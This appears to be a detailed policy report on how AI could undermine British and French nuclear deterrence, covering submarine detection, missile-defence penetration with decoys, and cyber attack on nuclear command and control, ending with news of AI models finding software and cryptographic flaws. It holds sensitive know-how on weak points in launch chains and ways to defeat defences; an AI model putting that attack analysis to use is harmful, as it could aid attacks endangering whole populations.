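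Magnetic sensors detect the distortion that a large steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. Coy explains that making them more sensitive adds little range, because the distortion fades with the cube of distance. A sensor ten times as sensitive works only about 2.2 times as far away, which limits the threat to submarines from the new quantum versions described in news reports. Even if each detector had a range of 10 kilometres, an attacker would need roughly a million of them floating in the oceans to watch the whole area, and would have to separate the submarine's signal from natural variations. Navies can shrink the signal further by demagnetising hulls or fitting coils that produce an opposing field.

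Pimpale's most speculative candidate is a detector for neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and no hull can block. The best existing detectors are enormous, and nobody knows whether the quantum effect that might shrink them would work. If it did work, it would overturn many of this comparison's conclusions about nuclear-powered submarines, but not those about Israel's diesel-electric ones.

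### Trailing a submarine with drones

Satellites might find a submarine now and then, but Pimpale expects only underwater drones could follow it continuously. A drone waiting outside the port could start following the boat as it left, without having to search for it. Britain is particularly vulnerable to this because it has one submarine base and usually one boat on patrol.

A drone trailing a missile submarine would have to stay with it for months. Missile submarines can reach about 20 knots. A small drone has limited battery power, and a diesel engine would make it noisy. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance. A lone drone has to manoeuvre to work out the distance, so it must be faster than the submarine while staying quiet. A group of drones can work it out by comparing directions, but the messages they exchange may reveal their presence. Pimpale thinks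 AI could let drones steer without human help, and that small nuclear power sources, which might take a year or more to develop, could give them enough endurance. Stefanick doubts that drones will be able to trail missile submarines reliably in the next decade or two.

A submarine that suspects a follower can lead it past friendly sensors, a tactic that Cold War analysts called delousing. If the defender's sensors are searching for the hunter while the hunter searches for the submarine, the chance that the defender succeeds first is

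defender's detection rate ÷ (defender's rate + hunter's rate)

If the odds are even, doubling the number of sensors therefore raises the defender's chance to two-thirds. That is a serious danger to a navy that might lose a nuclear-powered submarine and its crew, but an AI leader with thousands of cheap drones could afford to lose many of them. Britain and France, each with fewer than ten attack submarines, would struggle to chase them all away.

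### Can AI put the evidence together?

If no single sensor can track a submarine, an attacker might combine sonar, radar, lidar and magnetic readings, a technique called sensor fusion. Its main difficulty is false alarms.

Suppose an attacker divides ten million square kilometres into 100,000 squares, each 10 kilometres wide, and searches them all. Its sensors detect a submarine 99% of the time and raise a false alarm in one empty square in a thousand. Each sweep then yields about 100 false alarms and one real contact. If the sweeps are an hour apart, a submarine at 5 knots can have moved no farther than a neighbouring square, and fewer than one false alarm in a hundred will be followed by another close enough to look like the same object. After three sweeps, almost no false alarms remain.

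With a day between sweeps, the submarine could be in any of about 1,550 squares. On average, one or two new false alarms will appear in those squares, so almost every old alarm looks like a submarine that has moved a plausible distance. The attacker ends up tracking scores of imaginary submarines. Stefanick reports more generally that when false alarms become dense enough, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power.

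Decoys hinder a search more than random noise does because they persist from one sweep to the next. Russia's Surrogat, an underwater drone that imitates a submarine, has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres, or about six days at 5 knots. A defender could use such decoys in a crisis but would need many of them to cover a British patrol of 150 days or more.

RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further in a 2023 book that Fearon draws on, arguing from theoretical computer science that no AI could solve the data-fusion problem well enough for a disarming strike. In his view, too little information and too much complexity make the problem intractable, perhaps even for quantum computers. Fearon adds that the defender can keep making the problem harder by adding decoys. Bombers can stay airborne or hide, and a worried state could place weapons on the seabed or in distant orbits.

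Geist's argument is strongest against an attacker trying to track many submarines at once, because matching ambiguous contacts to many moving targets quickly becomes very hard to compute exactly. Following one target is a much simpler calculation, and the attacker knows from Britain's announcements that at least one submarine is always at sea. Decoys restore some of the difficulty by giving the attacker ten possible submarines to track instead of one. But an attacker with enough drones could inspect each contact at close range, where a small decoy is much easier to tell apart from a submarine about 150 metres long. The defending navy could still attack the drones as they approached.

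Asia Times reports that some Chinese articles claim an AI-based system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, caution that the system would need many connected layers of active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on how its targets sound. Britain has only four missile submarines, so the system would have few sounds to learn.

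### Could an AI leader afford enough sensors?

Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce, and that the leading state could then pay for surveillance on a scale no government can afford today. Aerospace companies spend much of their money on engineers, managers and paperwork, which AI could replace. For example, a star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

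The company accounts that Pimpale cites support a smaller saving. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies, research and development takes 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. If AI made both free, the remaining costs would be 31–51% of today's total, so rockets would cost about a third to a half as much. A tenfold saving would also require much cheaper manufacturing and components. That could happen, since some of those costs are also for white-collar work and suppliers would make similar savings, but the accounts don't demonstrate it. Pimpale also accepts that factories depend on unwritten practical knowledge, which AI may be slow to learn.

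Cheaper satellites won't find a submarine that leaves no detectable trace at the surface. More drones and seabed microphones would help even if each had a short range, because they would shorten the time between sweeps and allow closer inspection. The disagreement between Pimpale and the sceptics therefore depends largely on whether the leader could deploy short-range sensors across an ocean, and whether the defender could destroy or deceive them as fast as they arrived.

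Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, assuming that the major powers improve their sensors in parallel. Pimpale concedes that Stefanick may be right about the technology but expects AI to help one side much more than the other. Even without further AI progress, Britain and France lack the resources to match an American or Chinese sensor network. They are protected because nobody can yet build one that works across an ocean.

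### Why a second submarine helps less than it seems

Putting two submarines to sea, as Britain's military chiefs wanted in 1979, seems an obvious remedy. If each has a 50% chance of surviving and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. With four submarines, it would be 94%.

Now suppose the 50% reflects doubt about whether a new detection method works at all, so that it finds either every boat or none. The chance that at least one survives is then 50% with two boats, four or fourteen. Real cases would fall in between, since boats differ in noise, depth and location. But an AI breakthrough in sensing is the kind of event that would threaten all of them together.

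Adding a different kind of weapon can protect a deterrent better than adding another submarine. Suppose France had one submarine with a 50% chance of surviving and dispersed its Rafales in a crisis, giving them an independent 30% chance. France would then have a 65% chance of keeping something to retaliate with, compared with 50% if it relied on two submarines that shared the same weakness. In a surprise attack, the aircraft would still be on their bases and would have almost no chance of surviving. Britain has no nuclear-capable aircraft to disperse.

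### The time needed to adapt

Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead could build a useful submarine surveillance network in two to four years, but that new submarines would take five to seven years even if AI did nearly all the design work. Current submarine programmes are much slower. Britain began building its next missile submarines in 2016 and will take about 15 years to finish the first. France cut the first steel for its new class in 2024 and expects to need about ten years. The United States will not have all twelve of its new boats until the early 2040s, according to Baird Maritime's *Nuclear-armed submarines and US defence strategy*.

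*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a study from the Australian National University, warned that hiding these boats might be impossible by the 2050s, when they will still be in service. If research ran ten times faster, as Pruet and colleagues imagine, those decades of progress would take only a few years, too little time to replace a fleet.

They could make smaller changes much sooner. Without building a new submarine, a navy can alter its patrol routes, spend more time in deep water or under ice, inspect hulls for tracking devices and send out decoys. Drones and seabed sensors that guard the approaches to a base can also be developed quickly, and a middle power could design them with AI systems only months behind the leader's. But it would have to know that it needed these defenses. Satellites and fleets of drones are hard to hide, but Pimpale suggests that a leader might disguise its preparations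 by adding radar functions to an ordinary communications constellation such as Starlink.

Suspicion that such a network worked could be dangerous even before it did. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably would erode confidence in retaliation and increase the incentive to strike first. Britain and France could reduce that danger by buying decoys and protective sensors before anyone demonstrates a way to find their boats. Britain is already building the hulls of its next submarines, so much of their protection against the sensors of the 2040s will have to come from equipment the navy can add later.

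## Getting warheads past missile defences, from Chevaline to Golden Dome

A submarine that survives and receives its launch order still has to get a warhead through the target's defences. For most of the nuclear age this was the easiest step, because no country could stop more than a handful of long-range missiles. Only Moscow's defences gave small nuclear powers reason to worry. Britain spent about £1 billion on getting past them, and its files show how much trouble even a modest missile defence can cause a small nuclear force.

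### Why Britain insisted on Moscow

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union began to install 64 launchers around Moscow. Their interceptors, which NATO called Galosh, carried nuclear warheads of a megaton or more. These would explode above the atmosphere, where their radiation could disable an incoming warhead some distance away. Each of Britain's Polaris missiles had three warheads, but they fell close together on a single target, so one Galosh might destroy all three. A submarine with sixteen missiles could send only sixteen clusters of warheads, and the defenders could fire four interceptors at each.

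American planners dealt with the same problem by aiming large numbers of warheads at the defences themselves. According to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned* (2017), by early 1968 they had aimed more than 100 Minuteman missiles at the Soviet anti-missile system. A later plan assigned 69 warheads to one of its radars, more than the 48 that a whole Polaris submarine carried.

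Britain could have left Moscow alone and aimed at undefended cities. In a 1972 study, the Ministry of Defence admitted that this might be enough but thought it would be hard to prove. It reasoned instead that the Soviet Union had defended what it valued most, so a force that could penetrate those defences could by definition do unacceptable damage. Ainslie explains that officials moved the name "Moscow criterion" from the old requirement to destroy five cities to this new requirement to penetrate. Quinlan gave a further reason in 1977, that giving up on Moscow would turn tens of thousands of square miles around the city into a sanctuary. The historian Helen Parr quotes him in a review of Kristan Stoddart's research.

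Under this rule, every improvement in the Moscow defences obliged Britain to improve its missiles, even if the threat of losing Leningrad would have been enough to deter Soviet leaders. Britain fell back on other targets while it could not get through those defences. In March 1976 the Chief of Defence Staff recommended either firing at Moscow from the Mediterranean or switching to ten other cities, and the ministry soon suggested that five would be enough. Quinlan accepted this only as a stopgap. A middle power facing an AI leader might not have even that option, because a shield over the leader's whole territory would leave no undefended cities to target.

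### Trading a warhead for decoys

The Royal Navy wanted Poseidon, the American successor to Polaris, which would have let one submarine carry up to 208 warheads. Washington had announced it about two months after Harold Wilson's government agreed to keep Polaris. Patrick Gordon Walker, the Foreign Secretary, complained to Wilson in January 1965 that Britain's brand-new weapon had already gone to the junkyard, according to a discussion published by the British Academy. After difficult negotiations with Washington, documented by the National Security Archive, ministers eventually decided to rebuild the front end of Polaris instead, in a project first called Super Antelope and later Chevaline. American engineers had studied decoys since 1960, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, but the United States found it simpler to add warheads, whereas Britain had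 few to add.

Chevaline's designers removed one of the three warheads from each missile and hardened the other two against radiation. One stayed on the missile's second stage, and the other rode on a small manoeuvring craft that also released 27 decoys. Because a decoy can never look exactly like a warhead, the designers also disguised the warheads to look like decoys. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Not Always Get Through* (2025), a blog post based on Ministry of Defence files, gives 551 objects per submarine. Only 32 would have been warheads, two per missile. Even with 100 interceptors, Moscow could have fired at fewer than one object in five.

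Chevaline made the missiles better able to get past defences, but cut their firepower by a third and their range by 22%, from about 4,600 to 3,600 kilometres. The navy objected strongly to the loss of range because it left submarines less ocean to hide in.

Governments of both parties hid Chevaline. Wilson told his Cabinet only that a "little bit of modernization" was under way, and ministers approved the money in instalments of three to six months. By 1978 the cost had reached four times the original estimate, and ministers discussed cancelling the project. Francis Pym, the Conservative Defence Secretary, revealed it to Parliament in January 1980 and put the total at about £1,000 million. According to Hansard (1980), he refused to give yearly figures because they would reveal the timetable. The system entered service in the summer of 1982, about nine years after the government approved it.

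### Would Chevaline have worked?

In 1975 officials estimated how many Chevaline warheads would get through to Moscow. The table gives their results as Thin Pinstriped Line reports them.

| Defences around Moscow | One submarine | Two submarines |
|---|---|---|
| 64 interceptors working above the atmosphere | 12 | 39 |
| 100 interceptors working above the atmosphere | 1 | 34 |
| 64 above the atmosphere and 36 within it | 0 | 17 |

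These numbers may be unreliable, because the same source gives unimproved Polaris a score of zero in every scenario, even with no defences, which must be an error. The source also fits badly with the officials' more hopeful 1973 estimate.

Adding 36 interceptors reduced the number of warheads getting through from 39 to 34 for a pair of submarines, and from twelve to one for a lone submarine, which is what Britain usually had on patrol. Once a defence runs out of interceptors, everything else gets through, so a few more interceptors make little difference to a large attack but can make a small one fail.

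The bottom row also shows the main weakness of decoys. They are light, so they slow down much faster than warheads when they enter the atmosphere. A defence that can wait until then to intercept can ignore them. The Soviet Union had not deployed interceptors that worked inside the atmosphere, and British officials assumed that any it built would match the American ones.

They knew a lot about the rest of the system. American intelligence supplied most of the information, and Anatoly Fedoseyev, a Soviet designer of electronic valves who defected at the 1971 Paris Air Show, helped them assess one of the radars. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited how far the defences could grow. Chevaline took nine years to build, but it still faced roughly the defence its designers had planned for. An AI leader would not have signed such a treaty and could change its defences much faster.

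David Owen, the Foreign Secretary, and Denis Healey, the Chancellor, doubted that any of this was necessary. At a meeting on 28 October 1977, ministers heard the argument that the Soviet Union could never be certain of stopping every missile, even unimproved ones. The counterargument was that Britain could not hide a decision to give up, and that admitting it could not hit Moscow would weaken the whole deterrent. The four ministers ordered a study of the Moscow criterion. Ainslie found that officials then persuaded Callaghan to keep the report from Owen and Healey for six months, fearing the two would use it against Chevaline. So Britain never really settled whether Soviet doubt would have been enough.

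### When the ally builds the shield

Trident gave Britain a much larger margin against Soviet missile defences. The January 1982 plan was for each submarine to carry twelve ten-warhead missiles, leaving four of its sixteen launch tubes free for more missiles if those defences improved.

Ten years later, the United States brought the margin into question. It was planning a shield called Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, with 750 ground-based interceptors and up to 1,000 more in orbit. It also hoped to cooperate on missile defence with Boris Yeltsin's Russia, which meant relaxing the 1972 treaty. A memo that the blog Thin Pinstriped Line found in the British archives records the talks in March 1992. British officials assumed an attack by two submarines, each with sixteen missiles carrying twelve re-entry vehicles, the heat-resistant shells that protect warheads. The blog infers that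 many of the shells would have been empty. Of the 384 fired at Moscow, 40 to 45 would get past 350 to 400 interceptors, enough of them with live warheads to do unacceptable damage.

The Americans thought that about twice as many would get through, partly because of their experience with Patriot interceptors in the 1991 Gulf War. The two allies disagreed even though they had much the same intelligence and had both watched the defence for more than twenty years. But the Americans also said they had modelled British Trident missiles against their own planned shield, and that Britain would need penetration aids to beat it. Stephen Hadley, the Pentagon official leading their side, thought Britain had decades to prepare but might have to make "some adjustments" by 2020. He was even willing to consider giving Russia missile defence technology. The Clinton administration cancelled the American programme,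 which ended the dispute.

The 1992 figures look worse for Britain's present force. They imply that one interceptor stopped one re-entry vehicle almost nine times in ten. Against a submarine with 40 warheads, the same defence would have nine or ten interceptors for each warhead. Firing just two at each would let through only about one warhead in eighty, if failures were independent. Britain can manage with 40 warheads because Russia never built a defence of that size. SIPRI has described Moscow as remaining the main, informal target of British Trident missiles well after the Cold War. Evidence submitted to the UK Parliament on the 2021 defence review suggested that the Moscow criterion may no longer be enough if Britain has to deter two nuclear states at once.

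### How France kept up

France started from a weaker position. In 1977 Quinlan doubted that French warheads could withstand the nuclear explosions of Soviet interceptors, and suggested combining British submarines with French missiles. That year the French navy began deploying the TN 60, a one-megaton warhead and the first French design hardened against the Moscow defences.

France then improved its missiles in stages. The M4, which entered service in 1985, carried six smaller warheads spread over a wide area so that one defensive explosion could not destroy them all. The M45 followed in the 1990s with decoys and a new warhead, the TN 75, which reflected less radar. The larger M51 has been at sea since 2010 and received a new warhead a few years later.

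Reducing a warhead's radar reflection gives the defence less time. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of how strongly an object reflects, so a hundredfold cut in reflection shortens the range by a factor of about three. A radar that could detect an ordinary warhead at 3,000 kilometres would detect the stealthier one at about 950. At 7 kilometres a second, that cuts the warning from seven minutes to a little over two. Lower reflection also makes decoys more convincing, because a small decoy can imitate a faint object more easily than a bright one.

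The submarine Le Vigilant fired the latest version, the M51.3, off Brittany on 6 October 2026 without a nuclear warhead. China Military Online's *France's nuclear deterrence can hardly sustain Europe's "strategic autonomy"* (2026) notes that the firing followed the submarine's overhaul and took the missile from land-based qualification to launch at sea. France keeps the details of its decoys and coatings secret, so outsiders cannot say how well the M51.3 would penetrate a particular defence. But by replacing its warheads and missiles every decade or so, France has kept the engineers who know how to develop them, and it could use them again if an AI leader's defences improved.

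### Where a defence can stop a missile

A long-range missile passes through three phases of flight, and each sets the defence a different problem.

| Phase | Rough duration | What the defence must hit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engines burn | 3 minutes | One bright missile with everything still on board | Interceptors must already be close |
| Midcourse, coasting through space | 20 minutes | Every warhead, and any decoy it cannot rule out | Light decoys fly exactly like warheads |
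| Terminal, after re-entry | Under a minute | Mostly warheads, since air slows the decoys | Each site protects only a small area |

Boost-phase defence is the most dangerous kind for a small nuclear state, because it makes decoys and extra warheads useless. A submarine in the open ocean is usually far from enemy territory, so the interceptors would have to be in orbit. If each interceptor has two minutes to act and averages 5 kilometres a second, it can reach any missile within 600 kilometres, a circle covering about 1/450 of the Earth's surface. To fire two interceptors at each of sixteen missiles, the leader would need 32 within reach of the submarine at that moment and about 14,400 in orbit altogether.

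That number is far beyond anything in orbit now, but it is in the range that Pimpale considers. He imagines tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors, similar to the Brilliant Pebbles scheme of the 1980s, which the United States abandoned because of the cost. A second British submarine would force the leader to double the constellation only if it fired from the same waters at the same time as the first, because missiles fired from another ocean would meet different interceptors.

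### Golden Dome

The United States is trying to build a layer like this. President Trump ordered a national missile shield in January 2025. In May he put the cost of the programme, by then called Golden Dome, at $175 billion and set a deadline of about three years. Congress voted roughly $24 billion for it that July. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that orbiting interceptors able to stop only one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years. In late 2025 the Space Force hired several companies to build competing prototypes, and in June 2026 Pimpale wrote that the United States was still pursuing the orbiting layer.

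When Golden Dome began, the United States already had a much more limited defence of 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, built to hit long-range missiles in midcourse. They had hit the target in 12 of 21 tests. At that success rate, 44 interceptors would let through about sixteen of 40 warheads even if the attacker used no decoys, so today's system could not stop a British or French salvo.

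Britain and France do not aim their missiles at the United States, so even a finished Golden Dome would affect them directly only if the alliance broke down. It could affect them indirectly if China learned from it how to build its own, or if a later president revived the idea of sharing missile defence with Russia. Japan and South Korea might welcome an American missile defence system, but a Chinese one could stop the American missiles that protect them.

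### Counting decoys

If each warhead in a British salvo of 40 were accompanied by ten decoys, the defence would face 440 objects. Firing two interceptors at each to be safe would take 880. If the defence could tell the warheads from the decoys perfectly, it would need only 80.

This is why AI would help a missile defence most by sorting warheads from decoys and by making interceptors cheaper. If AI made interceptors so accurate that one shot was as effective as two, the defence would still need 440 of them. With perfect sorting it would need one-eleventh as many interceptors as with no sorting, and cheaper production could cut the total cost by a similar factor.

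The system must very rarely mistake a warhead for a decoy, because the defence would not fire at that warhead. The opposite mistake matters much less. If the system correctly dismisses 90% of decoys, 40 remain alongside the 40 warheads, and the defence needs 160 interceptors, which already achieves most of the possible saving. But if it has a 5% chance of mistaking each warhead for a decoy, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 40 gets through. If the chance of that mistake is 1%, the figure falls to 33%, and at 0.1% it falls to 4%. A cautious leader would have to fire at anything doubtful, which raises the number of interceptors needed again.

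AI can learn small differences in how objects tumble, cool and reflect radar. But it needs examples, and nuclear states rarely fire their missiles and can hold back their best decoys when they do. If warheads are disguised as decoys, as Chevaline's were, a system trained on ordinary warheads will also look for the wrong thing. The United States would start with a large advantage against Britain because it makes Britain's Trident missile. In 1992 it had already run British Trident through a model of its own defences.

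### What each side has to spend

Strategists use the cost-exchange ratio to measure how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender must therefore spend ten dollars for every dollar spent on offence, which makes missile defence a losing strategy. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would spend ten cents for every dollar the attacker spent.

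The prices are illustrative, and real long-range missiles cost far more than $1 million. The example also assumes a hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors, while Pimpale argues for a tenfold fall. That would bring the ratio to one to one, giving neither side an advantage. The table applies his prices, and the middle case, to the salvo of 40 warheads and 400 decoys.

| Sorting of decoys | Interceptors | At $10 million each | At $1 million each | At $100,000 each |
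|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 880 | $8.8 billion | $880 million | $88 million |
| Perfect | 80 | $800 million | $80 million | $8 million |

Even the most expensive case, $8.8 billion, is only about 1% of annual US defence spending. Radars, satellites and the need to defend many places would multiply that cost, but the cost-exchange ratio was always a better guide to a race between equals. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's. If intercepting a missile cost ten times as much as building one, the United States could match each British missile with roughly the same share of its national income, so the ratio never protected Britain as it did the Soviet Union. Britain relied mainly on nobody having built the interceptors, and cheaper manufacturing makes it more likely that somebody will.

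Pimpale recommends that a lagging state first consider expanding its arsenal, but concedes that each new weapon may cost more than the leader pays to defeat it. That is a serious problem for Britain and France if they compete on numbers. They would do better to look for changes that are cheap for them and hard for the defence to copy.

### Ways round a shield

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely than a disarming first strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a weapon that travels part of an orbit before coming down can approach from any direction. A commander could even choose the route by coin toss, which no AI could predict. Adding more of these weapons, along with decoys, would quickly make the tracking problem too hard to compute.

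This reply works less well for a small force. A few dozen weapons may never be too many for the leader's computers to track. An imperfect defence could also undermine a small deterrent, since one that stops 99 warheads in 100 would leave a British salvo of 40 with only about a 33% chance of landing even one. A missile that manoeuvres at the end of its flight still starts out as an ordinary rocket, so interceptors in orbit could hit it during boost.

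France can afford manoeuvring weapons, and *Strategic shift* (Felstead, 2026) reports that it is developing hypersonic nuclear missiles for aircraft. They would fly within the atmosphere, too low for interceptors designed for space, so the leader would have to pay for a second kind of defence. Britain has no comparable programme, and starting one would mean building both a missile and a nuclear air force to carry it.

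Britain's cheapest option may be to fill the empty places on its Trident missiles with dummy re-entry vehicles. Sixteen missiles with twelve places each can carry 192 re-entry vehicles, of which 40 would hold warheads. The other 152 could have the same shape and weight as real ones, so the atmosphere would not separate them from the warheads as it does light decoys. A defence firing two interceptors at each one would need 384 instead of 80, even in the last minute of flight. Britain would need the United States to supply the shells, and a full load shortens the missile's range, so submarines would have to patrol closer to their targets. After the 1992 talks Malcolm Rifkind, the Defence Secretary, wanted to keep the option of full loads for much the same reason. He also mentioned a small research programme on penetration aids, in case Britain later needed them. Neither dummies nor penetration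 aids would help against interceptors that hit missiles in the boost phase.

A nuclear state can also use cruise missiles instead of long-range rockets. Owen wanted them in 1978 because they were cheaper, but a study led by the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, Ron Mason, concluded that they were unlikely to do enough damage to meet any of the official standards. Low-flying missiles evade defences built for ballistic ones, but an AI leader with cheap sensors and drones could probably build a separate defence against them.

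Fearon suggests uncrewed underwater vehicles that submarines or merchant ships would release near a port. Russia is already developing one, a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, partly out of concern about American missile defences. A middle power could build something smaller, which would threaten coastal cities like Shanghai but not inland ones like Moscow. A vehicle travelling at 10 knots would need about eleven days to cover 5,000 kilometres, and the leader could hunt for it during that time with the same sensors that had found the submarine.

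Fearon's last resort is to smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities before any war. He points out that huge quantities of drugs cross borders despite great efforts to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. A nationwide missile shield would not stop a bomb already inside the country. A middle power could probably afford the devices, but thieves or the leader's police might find them while they sat abroad in peacetime. The middle power would also have to announce the threat for it to deter anyone, and the announcement would prompt a search. If the leader found a device, it would have a good reason to attack.

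## Blocking the order to launch: cyber attack on nuclear command and control

An attacker could escape retaliation without touching a submarine or its missiles by stopping the order to fire from reaching the crew. The 90% chance of the order arriving, used in the formula for the odds of retaliation, is illustrative, and Britain and France publish no real figure. But former officials and researchers have described enough of both countries' systems to show the route an order would take.

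### From the leader to the submarine

In Britain the Prime Minister would probably give the order from PINDAR, a bunker deep beneath the Ministry of Defence in London, though there are other secure sites in and around the city. Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, describes the next steps using only public information. Gower, a retired rear admiral, was once the ministry's senior policy officer for this system. The firing message identifies the targets and the time of launch. The Prime Minister authenticates it, and two operators then handle it together at every stage. It goes to the submarine by several routes, at least one of which should work even after a devastating nuclear attack. On board, two officers, neither of them the captain, check that the message is genuine and decode it with two sets of codes that match the sets in London.

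Closer cooperation with France has not added anyone to this chain. After the two countries agreed in July 2025 to deepen their cooperation, a defence minister told Parliament that the Prime Minister still had sole control, according to UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*.

A French launch order would start in Jupiter, a command post beneath the Élysée Palace, or in a mobile post that travels with the president. According to Pelopidas's *France* (2019), it would go to the chief of the defence staff and on through the nuclear forces' operations centre in Paris. Four navy transmission centres, the largest at Rosnay in central France, can send it to submarines by very-low-frequency radio. Rafale crews would check it against sealed envelopes they carry on board. France has a separate last-resort network for use after a massive nuclear strike. It reportedly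 relies on balloons spread around the country.

British and French submarine crews would have very different options if messages from their governments stopped. British missiles have no electronic locks and each boat sails with everything it needs to launch, so a captain cut off from London could still act on the Prime Minister's letter of last resort. French warheads need a code, and the analyst Bruno Tertrais, quoted by Pelopidas, writes that French captains have never been technically able to launch armed missiles on their own. If an attacker permanently silenced every French transmitter, the boats at sea might be unable to launch armed missiles.

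Pelopidas warns against taking the French account at face value. Officials describe their command system partly to convince enemies that it works, so they have a reason to leave out its faults. A 2008 law lets the government keep nuclear documents secret forever, and the few people who have talked may have relied on one another's accounts.

According to Kristensen and colleagues, less is publicly known about Israel's nuclear forces than about France's. Israel has never acknowledged its weapons, so it has not explained who can order their use. If it does store warheads apart from their launchers, an order would have to reach the people guarding the warheads as well as the crews, and reach them earlier. Israel is small enough that a messenger could reach its land-based units by road, but not a submarine at sea.

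### Where a small state has few alternatives

Jupiter and the French operations centre are less than two kilometres apart, and PINDAR is in the middle of London. A single attack on either capital could hit most of the people and equipment that handle the first steps of the order.

The transmitters that send orders to submarines are few, large and fixed, and a submarine in deep water has to raise an antenna to receive their signals. Britain once considered building a transmitter at Glen Garry in Scotland that could have reached submarines at great depth, but appears to have abandoned the plan, according to FAS's *Special Weapons Command and Control*. Satellites are a poor substitute when a submarine is being hunted. Pelopidas reports that a French submarine would have to surface to use the Syracuse military satellites.

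Software suppliers are harder to count, and Britain's most important one is the United States, which supplies the software in Trident. A country that buys only a few of each system has little reason to pay for several independent designs, so its backup networks may share components. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of disabling each of three networks, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. If there is also a 5% chance that the attacker can disable all three through a flaw in a shared component, the total rises to about 5%. Adding a fourth network with the same component would hardly reduce that risk.

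### What an attacker could hope to achieve

The simplest aim of such an attack is to delay the launch order. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that disabling an enemy's communications works only for a while, so the attacker must follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government. A submarine at several days' notice to fire can wait out a blackout, so the attacker gains mainly if it can use the time to find the submarine.

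This is a race between the engineers repairing the link and the hunters. If repairs take R days on average, the search takes T days on average, and neither is more likely to succeed on one day than another, the chance that the hunters finish first is

R ÷ (R + T)

| Average time to find the submarine | Repairs take 2 days | Repairs take 10 days | Repairs take 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 1% | 5% | 23% |
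| 20 days | 9% | 33% | 75% |
| 5 days | 29% | 67% | 92% |

Fearon's reply is therefore strong only against a state that is still bad at finding submarines. It also depends on quick repairs. An AI leader could follow the cyber attack with conventional missile strikes on the transmitters, which would move a small state from the left of the table to the right. Spare transmitters on trucks would help more against those strikes than better software.

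Decapitation means killing the people who can give the order. Gower explains that in a crisis the British Prime Minister may nominate deputies who can decide if the Prime Minister dies. A surprise attack might come before any nomination. France has a standing list, under which authority passes to the prime minister, then the defence minister, then people whose names are secret. A cyber attack could compound a decapitation strike by keeping the surviving successors from learning that power had passed to them. Shanahan, a retired American general, expects adversaries to use faked audio and video of leaders in a crisis. A convincing video of a dead president calling for calm might delay a successor for some hours.

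False data could also mislead a living leader. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses the incident to show the danger of immature automation, and adds that an enemy could corrupt the data used to train the AI systems that advise decision-makers. A false alarm is less dangerous for Britain than it was for the Soviet Union, because a government that trusts its submarine to survive an attack can wait to see whether any missiles land.

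A false report that the submarine has been sunk would be more useful to an attacker. Missile submarines on patrol don't transmit, so the British government cannot confirm that the boat is safe or has received its orders. If the attacker planted evidence of a sinking in British intelligence systems, the Prime Minister might give in while forty warheads were still at sea.

The attacker might not need to break in, because it could bluff during a crisis that it had read Britain's firing codes. The government could not quickly disprove this, and a boat on a patrol of 150 days or more could not collect new codes until it came home. A Prime Minister who had already decided to retaliate would lose nothing by sending the order anyway, so the bluff would influence the government earlier, when it was deciding whether to resist.

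All four methods are risky for the attacker, who can't know how a partly blinded enemy will behave. In *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Jones (2019) concludes that denying a country the use of its nuclear forces could limit the damage from an impending strike, but could also provoke unexpected actions by those forces. That risk is larger with British submarines than with French ones, because British crews can fire without a code.

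### What AI could do by late 2026

AI had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that did both without human help. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. A few days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first.

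The most alarming claim came from Senator Mark Warner, whom the American television station KIRO 7 quoted as saying that Mythos had got into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Warner attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* notes that the incident was an authorised drill and that the NSA has never confirmed the story. Testers in such drills often start with access that an outsider would first have to obtain. The claim still casts doubt on the assumption that classified networks are safe, but it doesn't show that AI can reach a launch system with no outside connection.

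AI was also finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In July 2026 Anthropic used Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company published a result that weakened the mathematics behind two new American encryption standards, though this was not a practical break either. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company became somewhat less confident in the long-term security of those standards.

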